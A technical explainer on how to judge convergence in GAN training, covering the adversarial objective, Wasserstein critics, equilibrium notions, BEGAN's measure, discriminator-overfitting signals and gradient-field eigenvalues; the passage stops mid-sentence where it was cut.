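# Measuring convergence in GAN training, and what such a measure would do for evaluation

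## How a GAN is trained, and what convergence could mean for it

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns from examples, such as photographs of faces, to produce new ones like them. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into samples, and the discriminator scores samples as real or generated. The discriminator is trained to tell the two apart, and the generator is trained to produce samples that score more like real data. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method. A trained generator makes a sample in a single pass through the network, which is still a large part of the method's appeal.

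Image generation has mostly moved on to diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, describes them as a foundation for many modern text-to-image systems. Some researchers still build complete GANs. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, report one that compares well with diffusion models on several image datasets. In 2026, though, researchers often use a discriminator as an extra loss when training another model. Diffusion models are slow because they take many steps, and a copy trained to do the same job in one or a few steps tends to produce blurry output because it learns an average of the plausible answers. A discriminator penalizes the blur. *One-Forcing* (2026) traces this use from single images to streaming video, *Stable Audio 3* (2026) applies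 it to sound, and *Uncertainty-Aware Consistency Distillation for Few-Step Video Generation* (2026) feeds the discriminator the internal features of a large video model instead of pixels. The training problems of GANs persist in this use. *AAD-1* (2026) reports unstable training and "motion collapse" in existing one-step video generators, and adds a warm-up phase because adversarial training from a cold start is unstable.

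It is hard to tell whether a GAN has finished training, or whether training has worked. Odena (2019), in *Open Questions about Generative Adversarial Networks*, lists two versions of this problem among seven open ones: when can one prove that GAN training converges from any starting point, and how should one evaluate the result? Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018) had already tried to address both with closely related numbers in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*. Whether one number can be used both to track convergence and to evaluate the result depends on what "converged" means, and for a GAN it can mean several things.

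### The objective and the training loop

Write p for the distribution of the real data and q for the distribution of the generator's samples. The discriminator's output D(x) lies between 0 and 1 and stands for the probability that x is real. G(z) is the sample that the generator makes from noise z. The objective is

M = ½ · E[log D(x)] + ½ · E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E means an average, the first taken over real data x and the second over noise z. Changes to the discriminator aim to raise M, and changes to the generator aim to lower it. Whatever one side gains the other loses, so this is a zero-sum game in the sense of game theory, with the two networks as players. The halves reflect a discriminator that sees real and generated samples equally often. The 2014 paper leaves them out, which doubles every value below (its log 4 is the log 2 of this section), and readers who compare published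 numbers need to check which version they have.

Goodfellow and colleagues alternate between training the discriminator and the generator. They draw a small batch of noise and a small batch of real examples, move the discriminator's parameters one step up the gradient of M, and do this k times. Then they draw fresh noise and move the generator's parameters one step down the gradient. Their experiments used k = 1, which requires the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion before each generator step would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, lead to overfitting. In his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), Goodfellow prefers to update both networks simultaneously, one step each.

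In practice the generator usually follows a different loss. Early in training its samples are poor and the discriminator rejects them with confidence. Suppose D = 0.01 on a generated sample. The discriminator computes D by squashing a raw score a into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function, and the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to a is −D, here −0.01. The generator gets almost no signal exactly when it most needs to change. The remedy, already in the 2014 paper, is to minimize

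−½ · E[log D(G(z))]

instead. Its slope (leaving the half aside) is −(1 − D), here −0.99. The direction is the same and the push is 99 times stronger. This is the non-saturating loss. It has a price that matters for measurement: the two players' losses no longer cancel, so the game is no longer zero-sum and no single value function describes it. A measure built on M then refers to a slightly different game from the one that the generator's updates follow.

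### The value against the best discriminator

Fix the generator and ask which discriminator makes M largest. Assume that D can take any value at each point x independently of the others. Then M is half the integral, over all x, of

p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)),

and one can maximize it point by point. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p/D = q/(1 − D), and so

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

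The best discriminator outputs ¾ where real data are three times as common as generated samples, and ½ where the two are equally common.

Now put this back into M. Let m = (p + q)/2 be the even mixture of the two distributions. Then p/(p + q) is ½ · p/m, and likewise for q. Each logarithm splits into −log 2 and a remainder, and the remainders add up to

½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

KL(p‖m), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/m) over samples from p. A divergence is a number for how different two distributions are, and it is zero when they are equal. The sum above has a name of its own, the Jensen–Shannon divergence or JSD. So against the best discriminator

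M = JSD(p, q) − log 2.

With natural logarithms, the JSD ranges from 0, when p and q are identical, to log 2, when they do not overlap. M therefore ranges from −0.693 at success to 0 at total failure.

Suppose, for example, that the data are half cats and half dogs, and the generator makes flawless cats but no dogs. The best discriminator outputs ⅓ on cats and 1 on dogs. M is then −0.477 and the JSD is 0.216, roughly a third of the way from success to total failure.

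Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that the distribution q converges to p if the discriminator reaches its best response at every step and one adjusts q directly in small enough steps. The proof works because M is convex in q. Real training instead adjusts the parameters of a network that produces q, and M is not convex in those parameters. The paper acknowledges this gap and points to good results in practice.

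### The Wasserstein form

The JSD can fail to provide a useful gradient for training the generator. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) illustrate this in *Wasserstein GAN* with data spread along a vertical line in the plane and a generator whose samples lie on a parallel line at distance θ. The JSD is 0 when the lines coincide and log 2 at every other distance, however small, because the two distributions then do not overlap. Its gradient with respect to θ is therefore zero whenever the lines are apart, so gradient descent cannot move the generator's line toward the data.

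Their replacement is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If one thinks of q as a pile of earth, it is the least total work (mass times distance) needed to reshape the pile into p. For the parallel lines it equals the size of θ, which shrinks smoothly as the generator approaches. A duality theorem turns the distance into a game like the one above:

W(p, q) = the largest possible value of E[f(x)] over real data − E[f(x)] over generated samples,

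where f ranges over the functions that satisfy a Lipschitz constraint: between any two inputs, the output may change by no more than the distance between them. Without the constraint one could multiply f by a thousand and get a thousand times the "distance". A network now plays the part of f. Its output is a score with no upper or lower limit rather than a probability, and for that reason people call it a critic.

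To enforce the Lipschitz constraint, Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every critic weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01 after each critic update, with five critic updates per generator update. They called clipping a "clearly terrible way" to enforce the constraint. It guarantees that the critic is Lipschitz with some constant K, but the value of K is unknown. At best, the critic therefore recovers the Wasserstein distance W multiplied by an unknown factor that depends on the critic's architecture.

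### Why loss curves do not reveal progress

An image classifier's loss compares its answers with fixed labels, and a falling loss on held-out images means a better classifier. In a GAN, each network's loss depends on the current state of the other network rather than on fixed labels, so it changes when the other network does.

For the generator that makes only cats, M is −0.693 if the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs ½ everywhere, which is also its value at complete success. As the discriminator learns, M rises to −0.477 and the generator's non-saturating loss rises from 0.347 to 0.549, even though the generator has not changed. If the generator then switches to making only dogs, its loss falls to 0, because the discriminator has so far seen dogs only among the real data and scores them 1. The generator still covers only half the data. The discriminator then learns to reject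 dogs, and the cycle can begin again. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* shows a version of this on data made of several clusters, where the generator produces one cluster at a time and moves to another whenever the discriminator learns to reject its current one.

A rising generator loss may therefore mean a worse generator or a better discriminator, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell which. Grnarova and colleagues report the same problem with a real image GAN, whose curves oscillate throughout training and don't indicate when to stop. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the discriminator is always the best one for the current generator. If it were, the ambiguity would go away, because M would equal the JSD minus a constant.

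### Three meanings of convergence

In the simplest sense, a GAN converges when its parameters settle. Strictly, this means they reach a stable stationary point, where the gradients of both the generator and the discriminator are zero and to which training returns after a small disturbance. Seeing the parameters stop changing is weaker evidence, because a learning rate that shrinks to zero will stop them wherever they are.

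A stricter meaning of convergence is that the generator and discriminator have reached an equilibrium, where neither could improve its own objective by changing alone. The meaning users care about concerns only the generator and requires the generated distribution to match the data distribution, q = p.

In the idealized theory, with networks of unlimited capacity, the last two occur together, because at equilibrium q equals p and the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. With real networks, the three need not occur together. This typically happens through mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of data it should ("modes" are the peaks of the data distribution). The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* describes total collapse to one output as rare and partial collapse as common, for instance many images of the same dog from different angles.

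Huang and colleagues recently trained GANs on StackedMNIST, a dataset with exactly 1,000 modes, and used a separate classifier to count how many modes each generator reached. With the classic GAN loss, training diverged early when they penalized the discriminator's gradients on real data only. When they penalized the gradients on generated data as well, training was stable and the generator reached 693 modes. Their own loss, which scores each generated sample relative to a real one, reached all 1,000 under the same two penalties. Both runs with two penalties were stable, so stability alone gave no reason to prefer one loss to the other.

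In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) proved that training converges to a local equilibrium if the generator's learning rate becomes negligible compared with the discriminator's and several other conditions hold, including that the discriminator has a stable point to converge to for each fixed generator. This result does not guarantee that the generator at that equilibrium reproduces the data.

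For the match with the data, Heusel and colleagues proposed a separate measure in the same paper, the Fréchet inception distance or FID, and it became one of the most popular scores for image GANs. One passes real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, records its internal features, and compares their means and covariances:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

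where μ₁ and C₁ are the mean and covariance of the features for real images, μ₂ and C₂ those for generated images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. FID makes no use of the discriminator, so it carries no information about whether the pair is at equilibrium, and it has flaws of its own even as a measure of samples. On a standard set of face images at 256 × 256 pixels, the GAN of Huang and colleagues scores 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a widely used earlier GAN.

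### Which equilibrium?

Write θ for the generator's parameters, ψ for the discriminator's, and L(θ, ψ) for any objective that θ minimizes and ψ maximizes. A pair (θ₀, ψ₀) is a Nash equilibrium if

L(θ₀, ψ) ≤ L(θ₀, ψ₀) ≤ L(θ, ψ₀)

for every θ and every ψ. The left inequality means that no other discriminator does better against this generator, and the right one that no other generator does better against this discriminator. If the inequalities hold only for small changes to θ₀ and ψ₀, the pair is a local Nash equilibrium. Gradient methods look only at the neighborhood of the current parameters, so the local kind is the most they can be expected to find.

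An equilibrium may not exist. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) give the example L = sin(θ + ψ) in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* At an equilibrium, the slopes in θ and ψ must both be zero, and L must not curve downward in θ or upward in ψ. Because L depends only on the sum of θ and ψ, it curves the same way in both directions, so wherever the slopes are zero, one player is at its worst point.

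One solution is to let the players randomize. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, each player draws its parameters from a probability distribution, and neither can improve its average result by changing only its own distribution. Such an equilibrium always exists if the objective is continuous and the set of parameters is closed and bounded. Ordinary GAN training, however, produces one generator and one discriminator rather than a distribution over each.

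The other way out is to give the players an order. In a Stackelberg equilibrium the generator moves first and the discriminator replies with full knowledge of the move. The generator's worst case is

φ(θ) = the largest value of L(θ, ψ) over all ψ,

and the solution is a θ that minimizes φ, together with a best reply to it. Under the same conditions (continuous objective, closed and bounded parameters) this always exists too, without any randomizing.

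Jin and colleagues argue that this is the right notion for GANs, because the original problem is a minimum over generators of a maximum over discriminators, and the order matters for objectives like those of neural networks. *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally* (2019) takes the same view and criticizes earlier algorithms for treating the players as moving simultaneously. This view seems right about the goal, since people keep the generator and usually throw the discriminator away, but it is less convincing as a description of the training loop. Simultaneous gradient steps do not favor either order, and the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* warns that they often behave as if the discriminator had moved first. The order visibly affects the results, because the generator's best reply to a fixed discriminator is to put all its samples at the point the discriminator rates most real, which is mode collapse.

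### Two small games

Two games with one parameter per player illustrate these differences. In both, one player chooses θ to minimize the objective and the other chooses ψ to maximize it, with θ and ψ between −1 and 1.

Game A, L = θψ, comes from the Dirac-GAN in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018). All the real data sit at 0, the generator puts all its samples at θ, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin with slope ψ. The sign convention is reversed here, so a higher score means "generated". Keeping ψ between −1 and 1 is the Lipschitz constraint, which makes A a miniature Wasserstein GAN. The discriminator's best reply to θ is a slope of 1 or −1, with the same sign as θ. L then equals |θ|, the Wasserstein distance between the generated point and the data.

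The only Nash equilibrium is the origin. If θ is not 0, the best discriminator has a slope with the same sign as θ, and the generator then does better on the other side of 0. The Stackelberg notion is less strict. Under it, θ = 0 solves the game with any ψ, because every slope gives the value 0 once the generator has matched the data.

Gradient training does not reach the equilibrium at the origin. With very small simultaneous steps, θ changes at the rate −ψ and ψ at the rate θ, so the pair travels around a circle at a constant distance from the equilibrium. With steps of size h, the distance grows by a factor of √(1 + h²) each step until the pair hits the boundary. Mescheder and colleagues explain that the discriminator's slope is steepest when the generator reaches 0, so it pushes the generator past 0 to the other side. Twice per turn, the generated distribution therefore matches the data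 perfectly while the parameters are still moving and away from equilibrium. The loss does not identify the equilibrium either, because it passes through 0, its equilibrium value, four times per turn, and at two of those points the generator is at its farthest from the data.

Game B is L = −θ² + 4θψ − 2ψ². It is a close relative of an example in Jin and colleagues, −x² + 5xy − y², and it has no dataset behind it. For a fixed θ the slope in ψ is 4θ − 4ψ, which vanishes at ψ = θ, and L curves downward in ψ, so ψ = θ is the best reply. Substituting it gives

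φ(θ) = −θ² + 4θ² − 2θ² = θ².

This is smallest at θ = 0, where the best reply is ψ = 0. The origin is the Stackelberg solution, with value 0.

The point θ = ψ = 0 is not a Nash equilibrium, even locally. When ψ is 0, the objective is −θ², so the generator can lower it by moving θ away from 0 in either direction, reaching −1 at θ = 1 or θ = −1. Because L curves downward in θ, the generator's best choice is always at an end of its range, on the opposite side from ψ, while the discriminator's best choice is always to equal θ. Both conditions can't hold at once, so B has no Nash equilibrium in single parameter values.

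B does have a mixed equilibrium, in which the generator picks 1 or −1 with equal probability and the discriminator stays at 0. The average value is −1, and neither side can improve on it. The Stackelberg solution puts the generator at 0, which the mixed equilibrium never does, so whether training on B has "reached the solution" depends on which solution is meant. The order of play changes the value by 1, from 0 when the generator commits first to −1 when the discriminator does.

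### What a good measure needs

A convergence measure is a number, computed during or after training, that is meant to show whether the GAN has reached a solution. Grnarova and colleagues proposed the duality gap, which adds up how much each player could still gain by changing its strategy while the other player's stays fixed. They proposed it with most of the following requirements in mind.

- It should have a known value at success. Otherwise a flat curve could mean that training has finished or that it is stuck. The Wasserstein distance has such a value, 0, and it survives the unknown factor K, since K times 0 is still 0. Any other reading is hard to compare between two critics.
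- It should respond to every kind of failure, including divergence, endless circling as in game A, and a generator that has settled into covering part of the data. Movement of the parameters would expose the circling and miss the settled collapse.
- It should work on any kind of data. FID depends on a network trained on labeled photographs, and there is no obvious equivalent for many scientific datasets. Grnarova and colleagues tested their measure on text, sound and simulated cosmological data as well as images.
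- It should be cheap enough to compute many times in one run. The exact value against the best discriminator would satisfy most of the other requirements, but approximating it means training a further network for every checkpoint (a saved copy of the networks at one moment of training). The training losses cost nothing extra, because every run computes them anyway.

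## Reading progress from the losses and the discriminator's outputs

Among GAN losses, the Wasserstein GAN's arguably tracks progress best. With an optimal critic, its objective equals the Wasserstein distance, so the value a trained critic reaches is an estimate of that distance. If the critic stays close to optimal, a falling estimate means the generator is improving.

For this reason Arjovsky and colleagues recommend training the critic as far as possible between generator steps, which in an ordinary GAN would leave the generator almost no gradient. To test the idea, they trained three pairs of networks on photographs of bedrooms. In two of the runs, the estimate fell as the images improved. In the third, they set the learning rate too high, training failed, and neither the estimate nor the images changed.

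They also plotted the corresponding quantity for ordinary GANs, M + log 2, which cannot exceed the JSD. It was often close to log 2, the value for total failure, and with one generator it stayed level or rose while the images improved.

*Face Super-Resolution Through Wasserstein GANs* (2017) supports this on a different task, adding detail to low-resolution faces. The critic's loss fell steadily in two kinds of Wasserstein GAN, while the discriminator's loss in an ordinary GAN oscillated. All three produced good images, though, so the oscillation did not mean that training had failed.

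This evidence comes from a handful of runs in which people compared smoothed curves with pictures by eye. Arjovsky and colleagues wrote that they did not yet claim to have a new way to evaluate generative models quantitatively, since a critic of limited size may underestimate the true distance by an unknown amount.

In Game A, the miniature Wasserstein GAN, the critic's estimate of the distance is accurate only when the critic keeps up with the generator. Suppose the critic reaches its best reply before every generator step, so that the estimate equals the true distance, |θ|. If θ starts at 0.85 and the generator moves 0.1 at a time, the estimate falls to 0.05 and stays there while θ alternates between 0.05 and −0.05. If the two players step simultaneously, the estimate is θψ, which swings between positive and negative values as θ and ψ circle. A distance can't be negative, so a negative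 value at least shows that the critic has fallen behind. The positive values are just as wrong, but their sign doesn't reveal the error.

### How wrong the estimate is

*Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced weight clipping with a gradient penalty, a term in the critic's loss that grows as the critic's slope moves away from 1 at points between real and generated samples. This method, usually called WGAN-GP, became the standard version of the Wasserstein GAN. Its loss curve also leveled off when it was trained on the bedroom images.

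*How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?* (Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin, 2019) compared critics' estimates of the Wasserstein distance with exact distances, which one can compute for small sets of images by solving the transport problem directly. For two sets of 512 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the exact distance was 24.78. After 500 updates on all 512 images at once, the critic with a gradient penalty gave 11.10 and the critic with clipped weights gave 4.00. Training on batches of 64 instead gave 3.59 and 2.34, respectively.

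The low figures for clipping are partly unfair, because its estimate includes an unknown factor K. But changing only the batch size changed the gradient-penalty estimate threefold on the same data, so readers can't compare curves from runs with different batch sizes either.

Training the critic for far more than 500 updates may not make its estimate accurate. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, gave a WGAN-GP critic 300,000 updates on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They divided its estimate by the steepest slope they found in the critic, to correct for its violation of the limit on slope. Across a range of settings, the corrected estimate was about a tenth of the exact distance of 41.21. In real training, the critic typically gets ten or fewer updates before the generator changes again,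 although it starts from where it left off.

In these tests, Mallasto and colleagues split one dataset to get their two distributions, and Stanczuk and colleagues took both of theirs from CIFAR-10, so much of the exact distance presumably reflects which photographs landed in which set. A critic that misses this may be less wrong about the underlying populations than about the two sets. A second experiment by Stanczuk and colleagues largely avoids this problem. They trained a WGAN-GP on points in the plane that form eight clusters, where a thousand samples are enough to estimate the distance accurately. By the end of training, the true distance was 6.92 times the corrected loss.

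When Stanczuk and colleagues trained a WGAN-GP on faces, its loss did not decrease even though the samples kept improving. This is a more serious problem for tracking progress than an error by a constant factor, which would not change the trend. They explain that the loss reflects how the generator is doing relative to the current critic, as it does in ordinary GANs. The estimates can also err in either direction. Mallasto and colleagues found that they were too low on fixed data, but that those from clipping and the gradient penalty were too high during the training of a face generator, which they attributed to critics breaking the Lipschitz constraint.

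Even a perfectly trained WGAN-GP critic would not give the Wasserstein distance. Milne (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport*, proved that the optimum of the penalized objective is instead the cost of transporting one distribution to the other when crowded routes add to that cost.

### Would an accurate estimate be better?

Mallasto and colleagues also tested a more accurate method, the c-transform. The usual critic scores real and generated images with one function and must obey the Lipschitz constraint. The c-transform lets the critic score real images freely and then works out, for each generated image y, the highest score that the theory allows:

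the smallest value of (distance from x to y) − f(x), over the real images x in the batch.

The method needs no penalty, and on the CIFAR-10 sets above it gave 24.77 and 24.16, where the true value is 24.78. When used as a training loss, however, it produced blurry faces that looked like averages of several people. The gradient penalty gave poor estimates but produced the best images of the methods compared. Stanczuk and colleagues found the same at higher resolution.

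The c-transform measures the distance between two batches, which is a poor guide to the distance between the distributions they come from. In d dimensions, the error shrinks like n^(−1/d) as the number of samples n grows. With d = 20, a plausible figure for the number of ways images in common datasets really vary, halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as many samples. Stanczuk and colleagues compared pairs of samples from the same 20-dimensional Gaussian, where the true distance is 0, and estimated by extrapolation that an error of 0.1 would require more than 10²⁰ samples.

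The batch distance also isn't lowest for the best generator. Stanczuk and colleagues compared a "perfect generator", which outputs real images from the dataset, with one that outputs only the centers of clusters of images. The centers are blurry, but each is fairly close to many images, and they had a lower distance on average. A progress curve based on accurate batch distances would therefore show blurrier images as an improvement.

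A critic that misjudges the distance this badly can still train a good generator. Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022) point out in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?* that the generator's updates don't use the value of the critic's loss. They use the slope of the critic's scores, which indicates the direction in which to move each sample.

To test value and slope separately, the researchers needed pairs of distributions for which they already knew the best critic and the Wasserstein distance. They started from a chosen Lipschitz function and moved each sample along a line on which that function falls as steeply as the Lipschitz constraint allows. This makes the function a best critic and the average distance moved the Wasserstein distance. No method they tested computed the distance accurately in high dimensions, but many gave a meaningful approximation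 of the slope. This seems to settle much of the dispute, since a WGAN can train well for roughly the reason its inventors gave even though its loss is a poor measure of the distance.

### BEGAN's convergence measure

*BEGAN* (Berthelot, Schumm and Metz, 2017) introduced a GAN with a built-in convergence measure. Its discriminator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, with reconstruction error L(v) on an image v. The discriminator learns to make L(v) low for real images and high for generated ones, while the generator learns to make images for which L(v) is low.

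To stop the discriminator from winning too easily, Berthelot and colleagues chose a target ratio γ between 0 and 1 for the error on generated images relative to the error on real ones. The discriminator minimizes L(x) − k·L(G(z)), and after every step a controller changes k by

0.001 · (γL(x) − L(G(z))),

keeping k between 0 and 1. If generated images are too easy to reconstruct, k rises and the discriminator works harder at reconstructing them badly. The authors call γ the diversity ratio. At low values the generated faces looked overly uniform, and at higher values both variety and artifacts increased.

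The convergence measure (unrelated to the objective M) is

M = L(x) + |γL(x) − L(G(z))|.

The first term is small when the autoencoder reconstructs real images well, and the second when the controller has reached its target ratio. Berthelot and colleagues report that M fell as image quality rose, and they show samples from points along the M curve for a 128 × 128 face model. They also halved the learning rate whenever M stalled.

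Some invented numbers, with γ = 0.5, show how M behaves.

| Situation | L(x) | L(G(z)) | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early training, nearly blank images | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Late training, varied and sharp faces | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Collapse to one nearly blank image | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.115 |
| Collapse to one detailed face | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Generated distribution identical to the data | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

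M separates early from late training and detects the collapse to a blank image. It misses the collapse to a single detailed face, because both terms use average errors and one repeated face can have the right average. The controller makes this worse, since it pushes the ratio toward γ no matter how varied the images are. Once the ratio reaches γ, the second term vanishes and M is just the reconstruction error on real images, which does not include the generator.

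In the last row, the generated distribution matches the data exactly. The two errors would then be equal on average, and M would be higher than for the collapsed generator. With γ below 1, M is not at its lowest when the distributions match.

M also has no known target value that would indicate successful training. A larger autoencoder lowers L(x), and with it M, even if the generator stays the same. Berthelot and colleagues acknowledge that their method matches the distributions of reconstruction errors and not those of the images, which is the underlying limitation. A low M means that a BEGAN run has settled into its intended balance, which is useful to know while tuning that run.

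### Signals of an overfitting discriminator

A discriminator can also go wrong by memorizing its training images. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* induced this by training large networks on only 1,000 handwritten digits, then evaluated the critic on held-out digits as well. With WGAN-GP, the critic's estimate of the distance rose on the training digits while it fell on the held-out ones. From the training curve alone, the generator would have appeared to be getting worse.

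Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, turned this kind of comparison into a control signal for StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for small datasets. Let D be the discriminator's raw score, positive for "real" and negative for "generated". Their two signals are

r_v = (E[D on training images] − E[D on held-out images]) / (E[D on training images] − E[D on generated images])

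r_t = E[sign of D on training images].

Suppose the average scores are 2.0 on training images, 0.5 on held-out images and −1.0 on generated images. Then r_v = 1.5/3.0 = 0.5, so held-out images score halfway between training images and generated ones. A value of 0 means no overfitting, and a value of 1 means that held-out images score the same on average as generated ones. Computing r_v requires setting real images aside, which is a problem when there are few to train on. Computing r_t requires no held-out images. If 80% of training images score positive and 20% negative, r_t is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

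The usual target for r_t is 0.6. StyleGAN2-ADA applies random changes, such as rotations and color shifts, to every image the discriminator sees, real or generated, each with probability p. Training starts at p = 0. Every four batches, the algorithm compares r_t with the target and raises p slightly if r_t is too high or lowers it slightly if r_t is too low. More augmentation makes it harder for the discriminator to memorize the training images, which brings r_t back down.

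Neither signal measures convergence. Suppose the generator from the first section, which makes flawless cats and no dogs, faces the best discriminator, with no memorization. Training and held-out images score the same, so r_v is 0. Cats score negative and dogs positive, and since the data are half cats and half dogs, r_t is also 0. Both signals look ideal even though the generator misses half the data. r_t can also be close to 1 early in training merely because the fakes are bad and every real image is easy to recognize. Once the controller is running, a flat r_t near 0.6 mostly shows that the controller works, much as a vanishing second term does in BEGAN.

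### Flat losses that looked like an equilibrium

People still judge convergence from loss curves. In *Hybrid Quantum-Classical GANs for the Generation of Adversarial Network Flows*, Paudel, Jha and colleagues (2026) trained three generators to imitate network traffic records, each with four features. One generator was an ordinary neural network. The other two combined a simulated four-qubit quantum circuit with a small neural network, and one of these included simulated hardware noise. All three used the WGAN-GP loss with five critic updates per generator update.

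The discriminator's loss for both quantum models settled at about −0.25 within a few epochs (passes through the training data). Paudel and colleagues took this to mean that the generator and discriminator had reached a stable equilibrium. The classical model's losses stayed noisy, and they attributed the noise to its larger generator switching between modes.

But the classical model matched the data better, with a lower maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples.

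| Model | Discriminator loss | Best validation MMD | Test MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | noisy throughout | 0.026 | 0.323 |
| Quantum | flat after a few epochs | 0.046 | 0.362 |
| Quantum with noise | flat after a few epochs | 0.050 | 0.360 |

The quantum models' own results also count against an early equilibrium. Their validation MMD did not reach its best values until epochs 19 and 18, long after the losses had flattened, so the generators were still improving. The discriminator loss of −0.25 is further evidence. Under the usual sign convention for WGAN-GP, it means that the critic still scores real traffic at least 0.25 higher than generated traffic on average, a difference that would be 0 if the two matched perfectly.

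Paudel and colleagues also interpreted negative values of the classical generator's loss as a sign that the generator was beating the discriminator without matching the data. The sign of the loss doesn't show this, because adding 1 to every score the critic gives lowers the generator's loss by 1 without changing the critic's objective. The 1 cancels in the difference between the scores for real and generated data.

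The comparison doesn't prove that noisy losses are better, or that flat losses caused the worse match. The classical generator had 1,412 parameters against 372 for the quantum ones, which alone could explain its lead. Test MMD was roughly ten times validation MMD for the classical model and seven to eight times for the quantum models, so the two sets of data differed in some way, and the gap between models is small compared with the gap between validation and test. Mean squared error between generated and real records ranked the models in the opposite order (0.751 for the classical model, 0.727 and 0.703 for the quantum ones), but that ranking deserves less weight because a generated record isn't meant to match any particular real record.

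In *Generative modelling powered by room-temperature polariton condensates*, Wang, Muszynski and colleagues (2026) trained a WGAN-GP to turn printed 0s and 1s into handwritten digits, using two different sources of random variation in the input. The losses also fluctuated in both versions, which the team regards as typical of an adversarial equilibrium. In the run they illustrate, one version preserved the right digit every time at its best checkpoint, and the other only 71.6% of the time. Because a collapsed generator can still have good losses, they chose checkpoints by the quality, variety and correctness of the digits.

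### What the losses can support

The safest use of the loss is to detect divergence. When Arjovsky and colleagues trained the critic with a momentum-based optimizer, the loss sometimes blew up, and the samples got worse at the same time. An exploding loss is good evidence of trouble and takes no extra work to monitor, but a stable loss is much weaker evidence that training is going well, as the quantum models show.

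A Wasserstein critic's distance estimate can also help track progress within one run, or compare runs with the same critic, batch size and number of critic updates. A long fall in the estimate probably means progress. A plateau is harder to interpret, and a reasonable check is to freeze the generator and keep training the critic. If the estimate climbs, the critic was undertrained and the plateau was weak evidence about the generator. If it doesn't, the critic may have reached its best or may be stuck. The check also requires extra training.

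Podobiński and Chudziak (2026), in *Financial time series augmentation using transformer based GAN architecture*, call the losses uninterpretable for judging convergence. They instead tracked the training of a GAN for price data with two distances computed directly between real and generated series. One was the Wasserstein distance. The other, which allows for patterns that are stretched or shifted in time, kept falling in later epochs after the Wasserstein distance had leveled off.

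## Checking whether training has settled: gradients, eigenvalues and rotation

Because the losses are hard to interpret, one alternative is to check only whether the parameters have settled at a stable stationary point. This check can be exact for small games but is much rougher for real networks.

### The gradient field and its Jacobian

Put the parameters of both networks into one long list (θ, ψ). Small simultaneous steps move this list in the direction

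v = (−∂L/∂θ, ∂L/∂ψ),

since the generator goes down the slope of L and the discriminator goes up. This is the joint gradient field. Its length, the gradient norm, is zero at a stationary point, so a norm that falls toward zero is the obvious thing to look for.

A zero norm doesn't show whether training would return to the same point after a small disturbance. That depends on the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of each component of v with respect to each parameter. Near a stationary point, a small displacement x changes at the rate Jx, so its behavior depends on the eigenvalues of J (the numbers μ for which some direction x satisfies Jx = μx). For an eigenvalue μ = a + ib, the corresponding part of the displacement scales as e^(at), so a negative real part a means attraction and a positive one means repulsion. A nonzero imaginary part b means that the displacement also rotates, at b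 radians per unit of time. The point is stable if all the real parts are negative, but if they are all zero, the Jacobian alone doesn't determine stability.

Rotation doesn't occur near the minimum of a single network's loss, because the Jacobian is then symmetric and so has only real eigenvalues. In a zero-sum game the two players affect each other with opposite signs, which breaks the symmetry.

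Papers use different sign conventions. Mescheder and colleagues define v as above, so stability requires eigenvalues with negative real parts. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) uses the gradients of two losses, one for each player to minimize, so its field points the opposite way and stability requires positive real parts. Other work uses the eigenvalues of the update step, which are 1 + hμ for simultaneous steps of size h, and stability requires their absolute values to be below 1. The eigenvalues below follow Mescheder and colleagues' convention.

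The update-step version also limits the learning rate. With μ = a + ib and a negative, 1 + hμ has absolute value below 1 only if

h < 2|a| / (a² + b²).

With a = −0.01, any step size below 200 works if there is no rotation, but the limit drops to about 0.02 when b = 1. A GAN with weak attraction and strong rotation can therefore be stable in theory and still need impractically small steps.

### What the two games do

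In game A, where L = θψ, the field is v = (−ψ, θ) and the Jacobian has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Its eigenvalues are i and −i, which means rotation with no attraction. The gradient norm is √(θ² + ψ²), the radius of the circle that the pair travels around, so a run that starts with a norm of 0.5 keeps that value indefinitely, even at the moments when the generator matches the data perfectly. With simultaneous steps of size 0.1, the norm rises, doubling in about 140 steps, or just over two turns. When the players update in turn, small steps keep the pair in a stable cycle around the equilibrium.

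The average of the parameters behaves much better. Because ψ changes at the rate θ, the average of θ over a time T is exactly

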